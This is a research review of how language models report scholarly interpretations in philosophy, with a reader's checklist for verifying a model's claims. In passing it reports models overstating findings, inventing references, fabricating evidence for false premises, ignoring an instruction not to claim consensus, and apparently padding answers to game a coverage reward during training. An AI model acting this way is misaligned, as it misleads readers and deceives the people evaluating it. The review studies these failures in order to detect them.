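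Scholars who defend a reading aren't perfect judges of how a model summarizes it, because they may accept a better argument than the one they published. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) guards against this by instructing markers to treat artificially strengthening an argument as misrepresentation and to give no credit for repairing its logic. Scholars also change their minds, as Skinner did about Hobbes's state. The checker should therefore ask a scholar whether the summary states what they argued in a particular work, including anything they would now put differently.

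To test attribution, the checker could remove the scholars' names from a model's list of readings and ask a specialist to restore them. A library catalogue can usually show whether a work exists. Most available measurements of citation errors come from science, not philosophy.

### How often do models drop qualifications?

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models preserve the limits that scientists put on their conclusions. Ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 4,900 summaries of articles and abstracts from leading science and medical journals.

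The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: a claim about a whole group without a word such as "some" or "many", a present-tense claim about a result, and a recommendation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained one of these and the original did not. In one trial, for example, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the dose or the period.

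The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts overgeneralised, first after a simple request and then after a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Every model in the table except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Across the whole study, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

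They also compared some of the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for a professional newsletter. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and university press offices might have done worse. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned to overgeneralise from their training texts, since scientists overgeneralise too.

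The part of this measure that checks verb tense would not work for philosophy. It counted changing "coffee did not result in" to "coffee does not increase" as overgeneralising, but people normally write "Korsgaard argues" in the present tense, whether or not they report her view accurately. The other two kinds of broad conclusion do have counterparts in philosophy. "Kantians permit lying to murderers" is a claim about a whole group, and "a Kantian should lie to the murderer" turns an interpretation of Kant into advice.

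The consequences can differ too. A broad claim about a drug may be true even if one trial was not enough to show it. Korsgaard's claim without its condition covers cases where she admits it may fail.

Models may also treat unqualified claims as stronger evidence than people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate the scope and credibility of conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated the unqualified versions as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This might help explain why models leave qualifications out, although rating sentences and writing summaries are different tasks.

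### Have newer models improved?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test on the newest models. In the closest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports. For each main conclusion in a report, software collected passages from the cited documents that supported, limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger than the evidence.

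On four sets of questions, 25 to 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored at least 3, compared with 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, because a human annotator who scored a sample agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Models still overstate conclusions, but asking them for care no longer seems to make this worse. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to match its claims to the evidence, its share of overstated conclusions fell from 61 to 44 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna's share fell from 29 to 26 per cent. Also giving the models the full text of their sources reduced the shares to 25 and 12 per cent. The instructions and scoring differed from those of 2025, so the models may not be the only reason for the change.

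Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. "Does Kant describe one world or two?" similarly asks for a choice between two readings, and a model may leave out the strongest qualifications to the one it picks.

### Summaries of abstracts

A model can also miss a qualification because it has not read the relevant page. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna relied mostly on extracts from search results, which were typically about 585 characters long.

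Abstracts are easier to get than full articles, but they may sound more certain. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B complete articles from eight journals and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was rated weakest in the discussion, which suggests that a model limited to abstracts could become overconfident. Thelwall did not test this directly, because the model always had the whole article.

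The two journals covering the humanities and the social sciences were the only ones without a clear difference. Only 193 of the 1,217 humanities articles received scores for all three sections, probably because many humanities articles aren't divided into those sections. So there is little evidence that abstracts in philosophy overstate their conclusions.

In philosophy, the greater risk may be that the short version leaves out the argument. Harvard's online record of Korsgaard's article has a title and publication details but no abstract. A model with only that record would have to infer the argument from the words "The Right to Lie", and its answer might be that Kant recognised such a right.

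### Mentioning a reading without defending it

Philosophers often describe views they reject. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* carefully works out which rule Korsgaard's argument needs, then argues that people who lie to murderers act on a different rule. A model could wrongly list the paper as support for Korsgaard if it confused discussing a view with agreeing with it.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in meteorology. Schultz had already led a review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. It found that 18 used the idea in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing. The researchers gave all the articles, but not the review, to three tools: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, NotebookLM, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Each tool had to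 classify each article and supply a quotation from it.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that matched the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Substantial articles classified correctly | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classified correctly | 18 of 84 | 19 of 84 | 50 of 84 |
| Overall accuracy | 35% | 36% | 67% |

The tools copied text well but often classified a mere mention of the term as a discussion of it. A tool that labelled every article a passing mention would have scored 82 per cent, but it would have missed all 18 substantial articles. The test covered one topic and counted any difference from the earlier review as an error, though another expert might have classified some articles differently.

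Suppose 12 books mention the two-worlds reading of Kant, two to defend it and ten only to reject it. A model that treats every mention as support would count 12 defenders instead of two. It would credit ten scholars with a position they oppose, and it might quote each of them accurately.

Sorting passing mentions from substantial ones would not fully solve this, because a scholar can spend a whole chapter rejecting a reading. The checker must also identify which side each author takes, which Al Kalbani and colleagues did not test. This can be hard even for people. The experts who studied quotations from Confucius agreed only slightly better than chance on the attitude expressed in a passage towards its source.

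The researchers also asked the tools to write a synthesis of the literature. NotebookLM's contained two direct quotations, one of which it credited to an article, although a referee had written the sentence in a comment on the manuscript. A tool that made the same mistake about Kant might credit Korsgaard with an objection that Wood made to her. NotebookLM's synthesis also described one point as "absolute consensus", although the researchers had instructed it in the prompt not to describe anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

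### Works that do not exist

None of the tools in the meteorology test cited an invented article, but many invented references get into research papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They looked up each title in databases of academic work, removed items that were probably not academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

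Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and attributed the increase to the models, rather than labelling individual references as invented. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

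By August 2025 the increase amounted to 1.91 per cent of references on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities and is the closest of the four collections to philosophy. In the other three, it was between 0.21 and 0.39 per cent. These figures include only the mistakes that authors failed to remove, so they don't measure how often a model invents a reference when someone asks it a question.

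Some newer systems seem to invent very few citations. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), an automated tool confirmed 1,346 of the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews that an AI system wrote for a computing conference. That system did a specific task in a well-indexed field, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's answer about Kant.

A reference can also be real without supporting the claim. If a model cited Korsgaard's 1986 article for the view that Kant's essay is about law, a search for the title would confirm that the article exists, but someone would have to read it to find that it doesn't support that view.

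Zhao and colleagues found that many of the author names in invented references were also invented, but that the real researchers named in them tended to be prominent. Those researchers had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than researchers credited in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent researchers.

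The comparison of names covered only papers in fields such as physics, mathematics and computing, but models also agreed slightly more often with well-known economists. If philosophy is similar, a model is more likely to give Korsgaard credit for a lesser-known critic's argument than to give the critic credit for hers. A reader might not question the attribution, because Korsgaard could plausibly have made an argument about Kant on lying.

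### Arguing from inside a position

A fair summary should also explain how a position works. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested this using the theories of the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls allowed inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefit the worst off. Nozick held that any distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their property without violating anyone's rights.

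The researchers described a world of living geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the ruling council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The researchers asked seven models, most of which were leading open models in December 2024, what would make this world just according to each philosopher. The case was new, so the models could not copy the answer from a textbook.

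QwQ-32B did well on both Rawls and Nozick. But Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's "difference principle" to Nozick, and Llama 3.1 8B attributed the maximin principle to him, which philosophers also associate with Rawls. Nozick was arguing against Rawls, so both models credited him with his opponent's view. Gemma 2 27B described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly, so a checker who tested only one of those skills would have misjudged the model.

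The models did worse on Nozick overall, probably because he is less famous. Models may also do badly on questions about obscure interpreters, but the ones that confused the two philosophers were small even for 2024. Asghari and Biały also graded the answers themselves, using their own understanding of the theories.

The researchers acknowledge that scholars read Rawls in contradictory ways, some as a defender of the welfare state and others as an ally of trickle-down economics. QwQ's answer suggested that shapes with fewer angles could keep some advantages if these "trickle down" to the others, and the researchers praised its reasoning as nuanced. A scholar who rejects the trickle-down reading might have marked it lower. To test whether a model is fair to both sides, researchers could ask it to answer once under each reading and have a defender of that reading grade each answer.

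## Do retrieval, training and better questions improve the lists?

A model that credits Nozick with Rawls's principle might avoid the mistake if it could look Nozick up. Developers can give models a search tool or train them to cover more views, and users can compare several models or change how they ask. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on lists of readings of Kant or Hobbes. Tests on other subjects suggest that each helps with only some faults.

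### Retrieval

Retrieval should help most with missing readings. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured whether it widens what models write. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, in 200 wordings taken from real chats. Software split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. The researchers then scored variety with a formula that ecologists use for species:

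Diversity = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*. A model that gave three readings of Kant equally often would score 3. If it gave them 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the time, it would score about 2.1, because the rarest reading adds little.

Models averaged about 940 for variety without retrieval, and retrieval added about 656. But even the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for a plain web search. That search used at most the first 40 Google results for each topic's name, so a careful reader could probably find more variety.

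The score increases with any new claim, true or false, so a model could raise its score by inventing a fourth reading of Kant. The score also measures hundreds of answers together, whereas a student usually reads one.

Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States and found that retrieval helped more for countries whose topics returned more varied pages (a correlation of 0.73). For five of the eight countries they examined, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one, and the reverse never happened. An English search on Kant could therefore easily miss German interpreters such as Prauss.

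Paywalls limit retrieval too. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) estimates that a system restricted to open-access work may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. More than 80 per cent of astronomy papers are open access, but fewer than 10 per cent of chemical engineering papers are. In the experiments described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), literature the agents could not reach contributed nothing to their work.

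In philosophy, a paywall can also distort a model's account of an interpretation. If the model can open Martinich's review of Sreedhar's book on Hobbes but not the book, its account of her interpretation has to come from a reviewer who thinks she is wrong.

Retrieval seems to reduce invented references. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 1,814 references in papers written by one AI system, which found none that were invented. That system also checked references in a separate step, so retrieval may not fully explain the result. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a database connection alone is not enough, because a model can still corrupt a reference while processing the search results.

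A University of Chicago thesis, *Cultural Interpretation Through Computational Collaboration with AI* (2026), comes closer to the history of philosophy. It gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a collection of texts from and about Song and Ming China, and had them trace how two Neo-Confucian schools, one rationalist and one idealist, understood loyalty, ritual propriety and benevolence. It assessed how well the models used the documents, handled the historical context, interpreted the texts and worked with a researcher, and found significant differences between them.

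The collection consisted mainly of primary sources and official histories. A model could do well by explaining how the two schools disagreed about benevolence, without knowing how modern scholars disagree about the schools. The thesis is therefore better evidence of how well models read philosophers than of how well they report modern scholars' interpretations.

*HistoRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system for historians that treats the model's text as a proposal for them to examine. Close reading confirmed that the model's interpretations could be "both surprisingly accurate and subtly misleading".

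### Training for range

Developers could also reward a model for covering more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a way of doing this for moral questions. The researchers started with situations and lists of perspectives on each, which a language model had written and people had reviewed. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score has three parts:

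- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, depends on how many of the listed perspectives the answer matches. Each perspective in the answer can match only one on the list.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3 points, depends on how far the perspectives in the answer differ from each other.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2 points, rewards a consistent layout.

The uniqueness reward discourages the model from repeating one view in different words. When the researchers removed it, the answers kept growing longer during training, apparently because the model was padding them to raise coverage. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage made the answers slightly more distinct, but they covered much less of the list.

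Training improved coverage. Qwen3 8B scored 27.3 out of 100 when prompted for several perspectives, and 47.2 after training, without such a prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the prompt. But this test used the same kind of machine-written perspectives as the training. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, which takes its views from people, Qwen scored 0.337 with prompting alone and 0.428 after training, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

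The score has no penalty for a perspective that matches nothing on the list, which is a weakness for scholarly questions. Suppose developers trained a model this way on a Hobbes question with five listed readings, and each match added 0.3 points. An answer with three real readings would score the same as one that also included three invented readings, provided the invented ones differed from everything else in the answer. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of matching a fourth listed reading would add 0.03 points on average, with no penalty if it failed, so training would favour guessing.

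A penalty for unmatched readings would help. If a model lost 0.1 points for each one, a guess would raise its expected score only when it had more than a 25 per cent chance of matching. The penalty would also discourage real readings that the compilers had missed, so specialists would need to keep checking the unmatched readings and adding the real ones to the list.

Nobody has shown that this kind of training produces invented readings. The method discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, and GPT-5.4, as judge, gave the trained models higher overall marks on a set of qualities that included factuality. But unlike a moral perspective, a reading needs a scholar who has defended it in print. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* defines diversity as the range of valid answers, which is a better goal for this purpose.

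Matching would also need care, because the reward relies on similarity software, which can score opposite claims as nearly the same. Wright and colleagues found that one such program gave a similarity of 0.94 to the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not. The Overton researchers trained their own similarity program to tell perspectives apart, and their results were much worse without that training. Someone would have to repeat the training for Hobbes, where "a person by fiction" and "not a person by fiction" are rival readings.

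### Asking several models

One argument for using several models is that it could help preserve rare ideas, which may disappear as people publish more model-written text and later models learn from it. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) simulated this process with small models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, then retrained the copies on their combined output for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

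A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four did best over the full ten rounds. Diverse groups kept their advantage when the researchers mixed 10 per cent of the original text back in at each round. This is some reason to want many different models in the world. But Hodel and West measured text prediction, not the content of answers, so their study doesn't show whether asking three chatbots about Hobbes would produce a better list.

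A student who asks three chatbots the same question can trust their agreement more if their mistakes are independent. If each model credited a reading to the wrong scholar 10 per cent of the time, and did so independently, all three would be wrong together once in 1,000 questions. If they had all learned the same mistake from the same web page, they could be wrong together as often as once in ten.

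Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent right. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree if they are more accurate models overall.

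Models are less likely to make the same error when citing works than when answering multiple-choice questions, because they can invent almost any title but have only a few wrong answers to choose from. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked citations from ten models and found that when at least three of them cited the same work, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that a work exists, but weaker evidence that it defends the reading the models attribute to it, because they may all have learned the same crude summary.

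Keeping only the shared answers would also discard good ones, as it would have with the quotations from Confucius. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, although the majority often was not. For a list of readings, it makes more sense to collect everything the models suggest and check each item than to keep only what most of them suggest.

### Changing the question

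A student could tell the model that it may answer that scholars do not really disagree, instead of asking for "the three main interpretations". Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt on scholarly questions, but Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested similar ones on general and medical questions in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They compared asking a question directly with methods that make a model look for false assumptions first.

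The methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones. Without supporting documents, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 per cent of the false assumptions from questions about cancer but accepted only 32.8 per cent of the true ones. With web search, it accepted 76.3 per cent of the true assumptions about simple facts from Wikidata.

This matters because most questions are sound. In a sample of 100 real chat questions, the researchers found false assumptions in about 13. At that rate, if Gemini performed as it did on cancer questions, only about one in six of its objections would be correct. A model told to be suspicious could similarly deny a real dispute about Kant or Hobbes, although such disputes differ from medical facts. A neutral question, such as "Do scholars disagree about this, or do they mostly agree?", seems safer than an instruction to look for a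 mistake.

It may also be better to ask that question before asking for evidence. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* examined 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. About 12 per cent contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had requested a report or article backing the claim. A student who asks for sources on a dispute that doesn't exist is making a similar request.

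Asking a model for a scholar, a work and a passage addresses vague and misattributed readings, but it can lead the model to invent works. Naser tested ten models on science and engineering questions, and none gave formal citations unless asked. When they were asked, the share of references that the researchers' software could not confirm ranged from 11.4 per cent (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5). Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones.

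Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested models on 144 questions, 24 of them in the humanities. One prompt asked for three or four approaches to a topic and eight references, which closely resembles a request for rival readings. Compared with a plain request for five references, it raised the share of references that the researchers could confirm from 38.1 to 47.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet, but lowered it from 9.0 to 2.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B. GPT-4o's small decline could have been chance. Restricting the references to recent years lowered the share for all four models, with Claude Sonnet's falling to 11.9 per cent.

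The models in both studies worked from memory, and most are now old or were small to begin with. Neither study asked for passages. The case for demanding them is that a named work and a chapter number give the reader something to look up, even if the model is no more accurate. A prompt that follows this advice might read:

Do scholars disagree about what kind of person Hobbes's state is, or do they mostly agree? If they disagree, for each reading, name one defender, the work in which they defend it, the passage of Hobbes they rely on, and a scholar who rejects the reading. Say which details you are unsure of.

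### Checking one reading

Suppose a model gives this answer, constructed as an example: "Quentin Skinner argues that Hobbes's state is a purely artificial person and not a fictitious one." A reader can check this claim in five steps.

| Step | What the reader finds | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Find the named work | Skinner's "Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State" appeared in 1999 | Experiments |
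| Confirm that its author defends the reading | Skinner does defend it there, using chapter 16 of *Leviathan* | Partly experiments |
| Find a rival who answers it | David Runciman replied in 2000 that the state is a person by fiction | Ordinary scholarly practice |
| Check the date | By 2005 Skinner was also calling the state a person by fiction | Ordinary scholarly practice |
| Look for what is missing | Simendić (2018) and Olsthoorn (2021) defend further readings | Partly experiments |

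The first step has the best support. Naser used a second model with web search to recheck 75 references that his software had confirmed, and all of them were real. Of another 75 that the software had classed as invented, eight were real. A reader who can't find a work should therefore try a library catalogue or the scholar's own list of publications before concluding that it doesn't exist.

A matching quotation is not enough for the second step, as the test on 102 meteorology articles showed. This step usually means reading the introduction and conclusion, plus the pages where the author discusses the passage from Hobbes. No experiment has measured how well readers do this themselves.

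The third and fourth steps are based on how scholars normally work. They change the verdict here, because the constructed sentence passes the first two steps even though Skinner has abandoned the reading. Searching for Runciman's reply helps with both later steps, since articles that cite it are likely to mention that Skinner changed his mind.

Those later articles also help with the fifth step. The experimental support for that step is indirect and comes from the results on web search and on polling several models. A reader can therefore search for recent work that cites both Skinner and Runciman, ask another model for readings that the first one left out, and check each new name with the same steps. For Hobbes's state, the reader should search in at least one language besides English. The reader can reasonably stop when new results lead only to scholars already on the list.
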